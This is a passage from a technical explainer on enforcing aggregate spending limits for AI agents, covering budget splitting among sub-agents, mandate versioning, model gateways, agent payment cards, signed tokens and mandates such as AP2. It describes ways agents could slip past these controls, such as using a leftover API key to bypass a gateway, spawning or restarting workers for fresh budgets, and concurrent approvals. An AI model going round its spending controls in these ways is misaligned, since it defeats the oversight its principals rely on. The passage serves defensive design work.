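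| No sub-agent gets more than the parent has left | $400 | $400 | $2,100 |
| The four limits add up to what the parent has left | $100 | $400 | $900 |
| The four limits come out of the parent's budget | $100 | $0 | $500 |

The second rule prevents any sub-agent from having more authority than its parent, but it can't by itself limit the sub-agents' combined total. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security framework, has a rule of this kind: ceilings can only decrease as authority passes down the chain. To control the total, the framework also has infrastructure track what agents have already done in the session. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the missing condition, that when a parent has several sub-agents at once, their combined budgets must not exceed what the parent has left.

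Even that condition allows $900 if the parent can keep spending money it has already given to sub-agents. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, prevents this by reserving each sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget. Eisenach and colleagues treat the allowance as a loan. Their software rejects a loan larger than the parent's balance and returns the loan when the sub-agent retires.

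*FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can see, instead counts every descendant's use against one ledger belonging to the original task, so creating more workers adds no capacity. The shared ledger also handles a case that Zhu and Wang raise, in which software restarts a failed worker under a new identity. If each worker had its own allowance, every restart could provide a new one.

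All of these rules depend on knowing who created each agent. If a sub-agent opens its own account with a provider and pays with a new wallet, the provider will treat it as a new customer unless the request includes a link to the original task.

### A mandate that starts again from zero

A limit can also reset when the principal and the agent stay the same. Dakota runs a payments platform on which customers can sign mandates that state what an agent may pay. Dakota's *Amend a mandate* describes a fault in its earlier design, in which customers had to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its limit. The system recorded spending separately for each mandate, so the new one started with nothing spent.

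Suppose an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit, and the customer cancels the mandate and issues a new one with a $20,000 limit. The agent could then spend another $20,000, for a total of $29,000 that month. Reissuing the mandate with the same $10,000 limit would have allowed a total of $19,000.

An agent couldn't do this alone, because approving or cancelling a Dakota mandate requires a signature from a recognised signer other than the one bound to it. But the people signing might have thought they were raising the limit to $20,000, not adding $20,000 to it.

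Dakota solves this by giving each mandate numbered versions. A change creates a new version, but the spending record stays with the mandate, so the agent in the example has $11,000 left. The signature covers the version number, which prevents anyone from reusing the approval of version 2 to create version 3. If the customer lowers the limit below what the agent has already spent, the agent can pay nothing more until the next period.

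Adding a payee could have caused a similar reset. Dakota lets customers cap what an agent pays each payee, and these caps add up just as Stripe's per-provider limits do. A new payee would therefore raise the total the agent could spend, even if nobody changed an existing cap. To prevent this, Dakota refuses to add a payee unless the mandate also has an overall cap on either the amount or the number of payments. Swapping one payee for another counts as an addition because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

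Even with the fix, customers have to cancel and start again to change the currency or to switch from a monthly limit to a weekly one. The record also belongs to one mandate on one platform, so a customer who cancels there and signs a mandate with another payment firm starts from zero. *FactGate* has the same weakness because a second top-level task for the same principal gets its own ledger.

The spending record therefore has to belong to something that outlasts the mandate. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a protocol for judging which agents are reliable, attaches violations to the operator's identity, so re-registering an agent doesn't clear its history. A running total could work the same way, with each new mandate inheriting the spending of the one it replaces unless the principal explicitly approves a new budget.

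### What stronger identification costs

How much identification a limit needs depends on who wants it enforced. If the studio wants to control its own spending, it can choose a random number for the meeting-room task and have its agent give that number to every provider. The providers can then add up the charges without learning the studio's name, and using a new number for the next task makes the two tasks harder to connect. But a regulator or lender that wants to limit an unwilling principal can't let that principal choose the number, so it needs a link to a legal person.

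That link creates risks. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that companies could use IDs to track an agent's activity across services, as they use cookies to track web users, and that a personal assistant's history could reveal a lot about its owner. Attackers could steal the database that connects IDs to users, or a government could demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

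An intermediary could hold the names and release them only for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Merchants would see a valid credential without a name, but the intermediary would know a lot about everyone. Anonymous credentials, which prove a fact about someone without naming them, might reduce how much the intermediary knows.

Identification requirements can also exclude people who run agents on their own computers. They have no deployer to issue an ID, so they might have to choose between using a large company's service and being refused. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free automated issuer for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. It also recommends that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits.

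An unidentified agent can evade its limit by returning as a new one. If a provider allows each unidentified agent to spend $20, someone can spend $2,000 through a hundred of them. The provider could cap its unidentified customers as a group, but then one heavy user could exhaust the allowance for everyone else. The provider might accept some evasion for web searches, but the case for requiring an ID is much stronger for large payments.

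## Counting at a single checkpoint

The simplest way to enforce an aggregate limit is to send all of an agent's requests through one gateway, which keeps the running total and refuses anything that would exceed the limit. Providers then don't have to recognise the principal or share records. Companies already sell partial versions of this, such as gateways for model calls and payment cards for agents.

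### A gateway for model calls

Cloudflare (2026) introduced spending limits in June for AI Gateway, a service that sits between a customer's software and the model providers. The customer sends requests to the gateway instead of directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and sets a limit in dollars per day, week or month. Cloudflare's documentation describes what happens to each request:

1. The gateway checks every limit that applies. If any of them has run out, it returns an error and the request never reaches the provider.
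2. Otherwise, it forwards the request.
3. Once the reply is complete, it calculates the cost from the number of tokens and the model's price.
4. It adds that cost to the running total.

Unless the customer chooses otherwise, one limit covers all the model providers. The design studio's $14 at one model provider and $6 at another would count as $20 against that limit. If the studio split the limit by provider, each provider would have its own $500 limit, as with Stripe Projects. Splitting it by agent ID has a similar problem, because every new ID starts with a full budget.

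The gateway also has to identify whose request it is counting. At launch, the customer's software supplied labels such as a user or team name, and the gateway accepted them without checking. Since August, it can use an employee's sign-in identity, according to Cloudflare's *Identity-aware controls are now available in AI Gateway* (2026). But an agent that signs in with its own service token doesn't carry a user ID, so a per-user limit can't count the agent's spending toward its owner's total.

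When spending reaches a limit, the customer can have the gateway block requests or send them to a cheaper model. Switching models lets people keep working, but spending continues unless a second limit covers the cheaper model. The dollar amounts are estimates, and the limits apply only to models whose prices Cloudflare knows.

### A card for the agent

A card issuer can act as a checkpoint for purchases. With the product described in Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a business can give each agent its own virtual card, with a spending limit and a list of permitted merchant categories. Suppose the studio gives its agent a card with a monthly limit of $500, and the agent uses it to buy the $310 projector:

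1. The merchant's request for $310 travels over the card network to Stripe.
2. Stripe checks that the studio's balance can cover the purchase, that the card is active, and that the limits allow it. If any check fails, Stripe declines.
3. Stripe then asks the studio's server for a decision. It sends the amount, the merchant's name and any labels that the studio attached to the card, such as an order number.
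4. The server has two seconds to approve or decline. If it doesn't answer, Stripe follows the default that the studio chose in advance.
5. If the answer is yes, Stripe takes $310 from the studio's balance and holds it.
6. The merchant collects the money, usually within a day, and the final charge replaces the hold.

The studio's server can use its own running total in step 4. If its total for models, tools and the projector is already $347, it can decline the $180 screen even though the card has recorded only $310. The agent can't override that decision, because the server makes it after the agent has submitted the order. If the studio doesn't set up a server, Stripe approves any purchase that passes its own checks.

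A card limit applies when the merchant asks for approval, and the final charge can be higher. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant gets approval for $75 and charges $92. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, spending controls don't apply to the final charge, which always succeeds if the purchase was approved. Hotels, airlines and car rental companies can collect up to 31 days after approval. The studio could dispute the extra $17, but by then the agent would already have gone over the limit.

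Lithic, another card issuer, warns that its spending limits can't block charges that arrive without a request for approval. It also doesn't restore a rolling limit after a refund. If an agent with a $1,000 monthly limit buys something for $900 and returns it, a second $900 purchase nine days after the first will fail. This may annoy an honest buyer, but it stops an agent from buying and returning goods indefinitely.

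People can also approve each purchase themselves. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a system in which the agent gets a one-time card for each purchase a person approves. The card can't pay for anything else, but the person has to notice when a series of reasonable purchases adds up to too much.

### What the gateway and the card miss

The gateway would record $20 of the studio's $527, and the card issuer would record $490. Neither would record the $17 that the tool servers bill directly. Both checkpoints could therefore report that the agent had stayed under $500.

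| Activity | Model gateway | Agent's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model call through the gateway | Counts it | Counts it only when the provider bills the card |
| Model call with a separate key | Misses it | Counts it only when the provider bills the card |
| Purchase on the agent's card | Misses it | Counts it |
| Purchase on another card or by bank transfer | Misses it | Misses it |
| Tool call paid from credit bought last month | Misses it | Misses it |
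| Free action, such as deleting a client folder | Misses it | Misses it |

The second row describes a common weakness. API keys are the credentials that software uses to call a provider, and a developer may leave an old one in a settings file. An agent that finds the key can call the model provider directly, so the gateway won't record the call.

The studio could try to count all of the agent's spending at its card by having the model providers and tool servers bill the card too. This works if they charge as they go. But if they bill at the end of the month, the $490 purchase of the projector and screen would go through first, leaving $10 for $37 in bills. Even if the card declined those bills, the studio would still owe the money.

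Prepaid credit solves this timing problem by moving the charge to the start. If the studio buys $40 of credit before the task, the card counts $40 immediately. But the card can't show how much of that credit the agent has used, and it doesn't count credit the studio already had.

A spending limit also doesn't check whether the agent bought the right thing. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent switches to a cheaper seller, it stays within the card's limit but exceeds its authority. The studio could have its server check the merchant's name before approving a purchase, or it could name the permitted seller in a signed mandate.

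### How far an agent can go over the limit

Cloudflare's gateway adds a request's cost to the total only after the request finishes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit, according to Cloudflare's documentation. The overshoot depends on how many requests are running at once and how much each can cost.

Let B be the limit and R the recorded total. The gateway admits a call whenever R is below B. Suppose that at most k calls are in flight at once, including calls that have finished but aren't yet in the total, and that each costs at most m. When the gateway admits its last call, R is still below B, and the cost of no more than k calls is missing from R. So:

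final total ≤ R + k × m < B + k × m

For example, suppose the studio's limit is $500 and the recorded total is $499. Twenty sub-agents each send a model call that could cost $3. The gateway admits all twenty because $499 is below $500, so the total can reach $559. That overshoots the limit by $59, just under the maximum of 20 × $3 = $60. With only one call in flight, the overshoot would be less than $3.

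Slow recording has the same effect as simultaneous calls. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total used for spending limits. An agent that places a $100 order every five seconds could have about six orders missing from that total, so it could go roughly $600 over its limit. A separate balance check might stop some of these orders, because Stripe deducts each approved amount from the studio's balance.

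It may seem enough to check that a call's maximum cost fits before admitting it. But if the recorded total is $490, twenty simultaneous calls can each find that $3 fits in the remaining $10, and the total can reach $550. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, separates a check of this kind, which holds nothing, from a reservation, which sets aside the maximum before sending the call. With reservations, the gateway admits a call only if:

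recorded total + existing reservations + m ≤ B

The gateway has to check the budget and reserve money in one step, so that it can't reserve the same money for two calls. If the studio has spent $470, the gateway can reserve $3 for each of ten calls and must make the other ten wait. If the first ten cost only $1 each, the total rises to $480 and the unused $20 becomes available again, enough to reserve six more calls.

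Card networks already do something similar at petrol pumps, where the total isn't known until the driver has finished. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, a US pump first sends a request for $1, and Stripe by default holds $100 until the final amount arrives.

### A gateway that reserves first

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies reservations to every model call an agent makes. This is meant to stop attackers from running up the agent's bill, for example by planting huge documents for it to read or error messages that make it retry forever. Before sending a call, the gateway counts the tokens in the full request, adds the maximum length of the reply, and reserves the sum. Afterwards it records the actual use and releases the remainder. If the outcome of a call is unknown, perhaps because the reply got lost, the reservation stays in place.

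Settled use, reservations and unspent tokens always add up to the original limit. Retrying a step or renaming an agent doesn't create new tokens. Interrupted work can draw on a separate recovery pool, but nothing refills that pool, so an attacker can't gain more budget by causing failures.

The gateway also handles tool calls, which may use no model tokens, and sets separate limits on their number, duration and result size. To cover actions that cost nothing, a single checkpoint must intercept tool calls as well as model calls and count the actions themselves.

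The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the agent has no credentials of its own, so it can't go around the gateway. The second is that no call costs more than its reservation. If one does, the gateway stops the run, but spending may already have exceeded the limit. Khan warns that the second condition often fails for reasoning models, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap on the reply doesn't cover. For these models, the principal also needs the provider's controls on reasoning length.

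Reserving the maximum can also leave money unused. Khan's default estimate reserved an average of 6.2 times what calls actually cost. Counting tokens exactly reduced this to 1.0–1.1 times, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. In a live test with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents, the default method ran 22 tasks, refused 18, and left almost a fifth of the money unspent.

### How real agents overspend

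Khan's catalogue of overruns shows what such a checkpoint must handle. Khan chose 21 projects from popular open-source repositories for building agents, each with either a budget setting or a user complaint about runaway costs. Khan then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These comprise the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that the maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

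To check that the search hadn't picked out unusual projects, Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without the cost keywords. Twelve had similar cases, though only one person classified this second sample.

| Cause | Entries, out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or wrong cost information | 22 |
| Growing context, so that each call sends more text | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
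| No working budget control | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spending at once | 11 |
| Software dropping settings meant for the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media using far more tokens than expected | 6 |

The causes cover all 110 entries, including the feature requests. A gateway could limit the damage from most of them without identifying the cause, because a retry loop and a growing context both use up the same budget. Wrong cost information is more serious, because a gateway that receives a cost of zero will let the agent continue.

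Khan also tested five existing controls on a retry loop with a cap of two cents. All five let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps regardless of price. The other two, including a gateway called LiteLLM, tracked spending but checked it only after each call returned. The runs were nearly identical by design, so 30 are little more informative than one, but the failures follow directly from how the controls work.

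Khan's own control, written in the programming language Rust, estimates a call's maximum cost and refuses the call if that exceeds the remaining budget. It never exceeded the cap. More unusually, it treats a budget as an object that a program can use only once. Spending from the budget consumes it and returns a smaller one, and splitting it for sub-agents consumes the original. A programmer who copies a budget, or keeps using one after giving it away, gets an error before the program can run.

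Khan included this version in the experiment on locked and unlocked counters, where three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units. Each call used 23 units, but the software estimated 31 in advance. Without a lock, the three sub-agents used 69 units in total. With a lock and a reservation, only one call ran, because two reservations of 31 would exceed the cap. The Rust version divided the 60 units into three shares of 20 and refused all three calls. With a cap of 100, each share was 33 and all three calls ran, again using 69 units in total.

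Rust's rules help here mainly by catching programmers' mistakes. An ordinary four-line counter worked just as well for a single agent, and a properly locked counter worked for several. The rules also apply only inside one program, so they can't prevent a second program from spending the same money. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue was written in Rust.

### Dividing the limit among sub-agents

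*Agent Contracts* also requires sub-agents' budgets to sum to no more than their parent's, and it suggests first holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises. If the studio's agent had $400 left for four sub-agents, equal shares would be $85 to $90 each, and any unspent money would return to a shared pool.

The proposal's tests included 50 research projects, each carried out by a team of three agents sharing 100,000 tokens. The agents' budgets never summed to more than the team's limit, but in one project an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the proposal's monitor halted it. The rule limits how much the parent allocates, so an agent can still use more than its allocation. The monitor can act only between calls. Capping the length of a reply reduces the excess, but stopping a large call partway through would require more support from model providers.

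A separate test had agents write and review code for 70 programming problems. With contracts, they used 90% fewer tokens on average, and their success rate was 52.9% instead of 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. It's hard to credit the token budget for the savings, because the agents with contracts used about 3,500 tokens on average, far below their limit of 50,000. They also had half as many rounds to revise their code, and their instructions told them how much budget was left, either of which might have changed how they worked.

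### Enforcing a limit and announcing it

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of enforcing a token limit from the effect of telling the agent about it. Agents had up to ten attempts to repair a short computer program, and after each attempt they learned how many hidden tests the program had passed.

The main experiment ran each of 136 tasks four times in each of five conditions. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts. Before each call, the software added up the tokens already used, those in the next prompt and 512 for the reply, and ended the run if the total exceeded the limit. As a placebo, one group received an unrelated sentence of similar length, stating that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

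| Condition | Runs that fixed the program | Tokens per run | Tokens per successful fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Limit announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Limit enforced silently | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Limit enforced, with unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Limit enforced and announced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Telling agents the limit without enforcing it did almost nothing to control their use. They used an average of six times the stated budget, and 121 of their 544 runs ended only when they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

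When the software did enforce the limit, announcing it raised the success rate by 4.4 points over silent enforcement, but adding the unrelated sentence instead raised it by 7.2 points. Compared with that sentence, the announcement lowered success by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. Showing the remaining budget on every turn didn't help either. Nabi and colleagues suspect that adding almost any sentence changes how the model behaves, but they tried only one placebo, and its mention of an evaluation may have affected the result.

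Enforcement cut the tokens used per successful fix by more than 90%, but lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. In a smaller set of tasks, success rose from 63.0% with a budget for one attempt to 82.4% with a budget for four. A principal who sets a tight limit therefore saves money partly by accepting more unfinished work.

The full study had 5,835 runs, but its main model was a small open one, far less capable than today's leading models. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a leading model on larger software projects but didn't have the money. Agents are also poor at estimating their own token use, whereas they can easily count orders or add up prices. The studio shouldn't rely on its agent to obey the $500 limit, but it should probably still tell the agent about it, since otherwise the agent might choose a $450 projector and have too little left for a screen.

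### When one checkpoint is enough

A single checkpoint works well when the principal wants the limit to hold and controls every way the agent can spend or act. The studio could run a gateway that holds all the API keys and card details and gives the agent none of them. The gateway would reserve money for each model and tool call, count orders and data separately, and answer Stripe's approval requests from the same running total. The $180 screen would then fail at $347, and any remaining overspending would mostly come from late fees and charges larger than the approved amount.

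The arrangement fails if the agent can get new credentials. For instance, an agent that can open accounts through Stripe's and Cloudflare's protocol could obtain a key that the gateway has never handled. A checkpoint run by the principal is also of little use to a regulator or lender who doubts the principal.

Even a willing principal becomes dependent on the checkpoint. If it fails, either all work stops or requests go through uncounted. The studio faces this choice when deciding what Stripe should do if the studio's server doesn't answer within two seconds. Declining the purchase protects the limit but might block a legitimate order, while approving it lets the agent spend without the server's check. With some card setups, the card network can approve purchases by itself when Stripe doesn't respond. A gateway that holds every credential is also an attractive target for thieves.

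The company that runs the gateway may have its own interests too. Cloudflare's documentation shows how to switch from an Anthropic model to a cheaper one when a customer reaches a limit, and the cheaper model in the example runs on Cloudflare's service. The switch may well save the customer money, but it also moves business to Cloudflare, which does the counting.

A checkpoint that all agent activity passes through can also reveal a lot about the people using the agents. Cloudflare's logs can record an employee's email address and team with each request. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Identity-Aware AI Gateway to track who is using AI* (2026) reports that a companion feature learns each person's normal AI use and alerts the company's teams. A card issuer sees the merchants, amounts and times. If the studio combined these records, whoever ran the checkpoint could follow a purchase from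 an employee's first question to the final payment, although enforcing the $500 limit requires only the prices.

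## Writing the limit into a signed token or mandate

A gateway can count only the requests that pass through it. The design studio could instead write its $500 limit into a token, a signed piece of data that the agent carries from one provider to the next. Even a provider that had never dealt with the studio could then check what the studio had allowed. But the token's contents are fixed when the studio signs it, so they don't show how much of the $500 is left after each purchase.

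### How strangers can check the same permission

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The studio signs the token with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the studio signed the token and nobody has altered it. Providers also need to know that the public key belongs to the studio. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets an organisation publish its public key on its own website.

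The protocol also lets an agent narrow its authority before passing it on. In Prakash's example, a user asks for research on climate policy:

1. The user's system signs a token that allows searches and email, with a budget of 500 cents. It lasts 30 minutes.
2. The managing agent hands the search to a specialist. It adds a block to the token that allows only searches and 100 cents, and signs the block with its own key.
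3. The specialist sends the token to a search server along with its request.
4. The server checks every signature, confirms that the second block stays within the first, and returns the results.
5. The specialist can add a final block recording the outcome and the cost, which was 3 cents.

The specialist can't restore its access to email or raise its budget to 200 cents, because the server would reject the token. In Prakash's tests, the software rejected all 100 attempts to widen a token in ways like these.

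Under OAuth, an older design, only the server that issues a token can narrow what it permits. Macaroons, another older format, let the holder narrow a token, but every provider that checks one needs the secret used to create it, so any provider could forge tokens. With public keys, holders can narrow tokens themselves, and providers can check tokens without being able to forge them. Checking a token takes less than a millisecond even after five hand-offs, because the server needs only the token and the public keys.

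A September draft published by the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, defines a way for a web server to require proof of an agent's spending authority before doing any work, so ordinary websites may eventually be able to ask for it.

### Why the token's budget is only a ceiling

The budget in an Agent Identity Protocol token is a ceiling for that token. When an agent makes a call, the server checks that the stated budget isn't negative, but it doesn't track what the agent has already spent. Prakash leaves tracking total spending to the runtime.

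The managing agent in the example could therefore give ten specialists 100 cents each, and every token would be valid even though the total came to 1,000 cents. A single specialist could also take its 100-cent token to ten search servers and spend 100 cents at each, and no server could detect the overspending.

The rule that authority can only narrow doesn't protect the studio's total either, because it compares a sub-agent's budget with the parent's ceiling, not with the money the parent has left. A parent agent that had already spent $100 of its $500 could still give each sub-agent a budget of $500.

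Prakash also ran 600 simulated attacks of six kinds, including forged and expired tokens, and the software stopped all of them. None of the attacks involved spending the same budget twice, so the result is little evidence of whether the software can enforce aggregate limits.

The final block records a cost, and a runtime could add these costs up. But the block is optional, and the agent that did the work reports the cost itself, after the money has been spent. Another party can countersign the figure, but the protocol doesn't require this. The protocol also relies on tokens expiring, usually within an hour, rather than on cancelling them. If the runtime found that the budget had been used up, tokens it had already issued would still pass providers' checks until they expired.

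Under MPCP's *SignedBudgetAuthorization (SBA)*, part of a payment protocol, a "session authority" keeps the running total and signs a payment only if enough of the budget remains. The party that verifies the payment checks only that the amount does not exceed the overall maximum. This can enforce a total if every payment needs the session authority's signature and nobody can use a signature twice. The session authority is in effect a gateway, and parties with no prior relationship to it can verify its approval.

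Schrock (2026) similarly concludes in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token can't by itself enforce a budget shared by several copies of a service, or make it safe to retry a payment whose outcome is unknown. The draft therefore adds a lasting record in which the software reserves money before it acts.

### Open and closed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies signed permissions to shopping. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, further standards work will take place at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for sign-in standards.

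AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. Either kind can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which approves one particular purchase. In AP2's example, an open payment mandate allows up to $200 at one merchant and lasts an hour. The agent finds a pair of sneakers for $199 and signs a closed mandate for that amount.

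AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who checks what. If the studio wanted its agent to shop unsupervised, the process would be:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, and the studio approves them on a screen run by ordinary software, not by a language model. The signed open mandates contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final order.
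3. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for that order. It sends this and the open payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet.
4. The wallet checks that the payment meets the studio's conditions and releases a payment token for that order. The card network may check the mandates too.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the payment token belongs to the order.
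6. The processor issues a signed receipt, which goes to the agent, the wallet and, where there is one, the card network.

If a verifier doesn't recognise one of the conditions, it has to treat that condition as failed. This means a wallet can't skip a budget check just because its developers never built one.

### Who adds up the payments

AP2 comes closer to an aggregate limit than the Agent Identity Protocol does, because its budget rule depends on earlier payments. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a verifier may approve a payment under the "payment.budget" condition only if:

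new payment + all earlier approved payments ≤ maximum

The verifier must then add the new payment to the total. The budget is used with a second condition, which lets the agent reuse the mandate, for example monthly or on demand, and can cap the number of uses. The budget has no reset date, so if the studio signed a $1,000 mandate for a $100 monthly subscription, the money would run out after ten payments.

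The rule requires a running total, but AP2 doesn't specify who keeps it. The wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor all verify payment mandates. If one wallet handles every payment, it can add them up. But suppose the studio's $500 mandate allows a card held in one wallet and a bank account held in another. After the first wallet approves the $310 projector, the second has no record of that payment and could still approve up to $500. Together they could approve $1,000, even though each wallet's own records would show it within the limit.

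The agent receives every receipt and is supposed to reduce the scope of the open mandate after each successful purchase, but AP2 doesn't explain how the reduction would reach a second wallet. The studio can avoid this problem by listing only one permitted payment method, so that one wallet checks every purchase. That check still wouldn't cover the $37 that the model providers and tool servers bill separately.

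If the studio's checkout mandate lists a projector and a screen, AP2 accepts only a single order that contains both. To buy them from two merchants, the studio would need two checkout mandates. Each open payment mandate has to refer to a particular checkout mandate, so the studio would also need two payment mandates, each with its own budget. Alternatively, one checkout mandate could name the two merchants but not the items, which would let the agent buy anything either merchant sells.

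### Two approvals at the same moment

Even verifiers that share their records can approve too much. Suppose an agent has spent $700 of a $1,000 mandate, and two wallets both have the correct total. If the agent asks each wallet to approve a separate $250 payment at the same time, both can approve, bringing the total to $1,200.

| Event | First wallet's total | Second wallet's total | Actual total approved |
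|---|---|---|---|
| Both wallets calculate $700 + $250 = $950 | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| The first wallet approves its payment | $950 | $700 | $950 |
| The second approves before hearing from the first | $950 | $950 | $1,200 |
| The wallets exchange records | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

Each wallet applied the budget rule correctly to the total it had, but together they exceeded the limit by $200. If $r remains and n verifiers check at once, they can approve up to n × r, which exceeds the limit by (n − 1) × r. With $300 remaining, two wallets could overshoot by up to $300 and five by up to $1,200. The same thing can happen inside one company if two of its servers keep separate copies of the total.

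Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't resolve this. Its main protection is a rule that the agent must not present an open mandate again until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. An agent that followed this rule would never send both requests at once. Read literally, the rule also stops the agent from reusing a mandate after a successful purchase, since a success produces no rejection. That contradicts the condition that allows repeated use. Presumably the agent is meant to wait for a receipt showing either success or rejection, but the specification should make that explicit.

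The larger problem is that the rule depends on the agent. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. Yet AP2's *Implementation Considerations* lists preventing double spending as one of the agent's tasks. Wallets, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, and a wallet can't reject an overlap it doesn't know about.

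AP2 suggests that ordinary code, which an attacker can't persuade, could check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. If that code kept one running total and held the only copy of the key, it would refuse the second $250. This is another gateway, so it would do little for an outsider who distrusts the studio.

A wallet could also refuse a purchase whenever it can't be sure of the total. AP2 has an error code for a condition that a verifier can't check, and the studio can then return to approve the purchase directly. This would protect the limit, but if the wallets could never be sure of the total, the studio would have to approve every purchase itself. Reserving the money in a shared counter before approval would avoid that.

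### Cents or dollars

AP2 also uses inconsistent units for amounts. Payments are in whole cents, so 27999 means $279.99. The minimum and maximum for a single purchase are supposed to be in cents too, but the example in their definition uses 10.00 and 100.50. A longer example on the same page uses 20000 for $200. The budget is defined only as a "number", and its example, 1000.00, has no unit.

A developer would probably read 1000.00 as $1,000. But a wallet that compared it directly with a payment in cents would reject anything over $10. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the studio wrote 100000 to mean $1,000 in cents, and a wallet read the number as dollars, the limit would become $100,000. The signature would be valid in both cases because it protects only the number, not how a wallet interprets it.

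The Agent Identity Protocol has a similar inconsistency. Prakash specifies whole cents but gives an example with budgets of 5.00 and 0.50. Until the specifications use one unit consistently, developers could test each wallet with one order slightly above the intended limit and one slightly below.

### Verifiable Intent

On 5 March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, an open specification for recording what a cardholder has authorised an agent to do. It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase in a tamper-resistant record (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It is compatible with AP2 and can work with other protocols.

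The record has up to three signed layers, according to Legal Context Protocol. The card issuer signs the first, which ties a person to a payment method and lasts about a year. The user signs the second, which sets conditions such as amounts and merchant categories. When the agent acts alone, the second layer lasts 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent signs a third layer for its action.

Selective disclosure lets the agent reveal only the parts of this record that a recipient needs. Suppose the studio permits ten merchants. Before the studio signs, the software combines each merchant's name with random data and converts the result into a short code called a hash. The studio's signature covers the ten hashes. To buy the projector, the agent reveals one name and its random data. The recipient recalculates the hash and confirms that it is among those the studio signed, without learning the other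 nine names. The random data prevents anyone from working out the hidden names by hashing a list of likely merchants.

This is good for privacy, but it doesn't help anyone calculate a total. The agent can disclose only what the studio signed, and the studio signed before any purchases took place.

Verifiable Intent's payment conditions include budgets and repeated payments, according to a third-party draft published by the IETF. As with AP2, a cumulative budget needs a record of earlier payments. Fourez gives the example of an agent that books travel within a budget, but doesn't explain who would add up the bookings. Mastercard could add up payments on its own network, but it couldn't include a bank transfer or a purchase on another network's card unless someone reported it.

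Under the 30-day maximum, a company that wanted an annual limit would need at least 13 authorisations. If each one began with nothing spent, the limit would reset every time, as it did in Dakota's earlier design when customers replaced a mandate.

### EMVCo's plan for shared access

A card issuer may receive a payment request without knowing what the cardholder asked the agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed Intent Services to address this. These services would let the parties to a card payment register what a consumer has authorised, and retrieve and manage that record before, during and after a transaction. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and to mark the payments they make.

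A service that records the original instructions could give every party to a card payment access to the same limit. It would also have to record approved payments, because otherwise each party would see a limit of $1,000 without knowing that $700 had already been spent. The service would cover only card payments.

Looking up the current total wouldn't be enough either, because reading the balance doesn't reserve any of it, as Dakota warns about its own budget check. Unless EMVCo's service also set the money aside, the two wallets could still approve $250 each.

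## Sharing one counter or dividing the budget in advance

The two wallets could approve $500 against a remaining $300 because both drew on the same money. The principal can prevent this by making the wallets reserve money in one shared counter before they approve anything, or by giving each wallet its own part of the $300 in advance (preallocation).

A shared counter lets the agent use the whole budget at any provider, but a provider that can't reach the counter has to refuse every request. If the budget is divided in advance, each provider can approve requests without contacting anyone, but the agent can't use one provider's share at another.

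### $500 over five providers

Suppose the design studio divides its $500 equally among five providers. Each can approve up to $100, so the total can't exceed $500 even if the providers never communicate. But a $150 purchase at any one of them fails, even if the other four haven't used any of their combined $400.

| Situation | One shared counter of $500 | Five shares of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to spend $150 at one provider | The purchase succeeds | The purchase fails |
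| Two providers receive $300 orders at the same moment | One order succeeds | Both orders fail |
| A provider loses its connection for an hour | It can't approve anything | It can spend what is left of its $100 |
| The agent starts using a sixth provider | The new provider can draw on the counter immediately | The new provider has nothing until another gives up part of its share |

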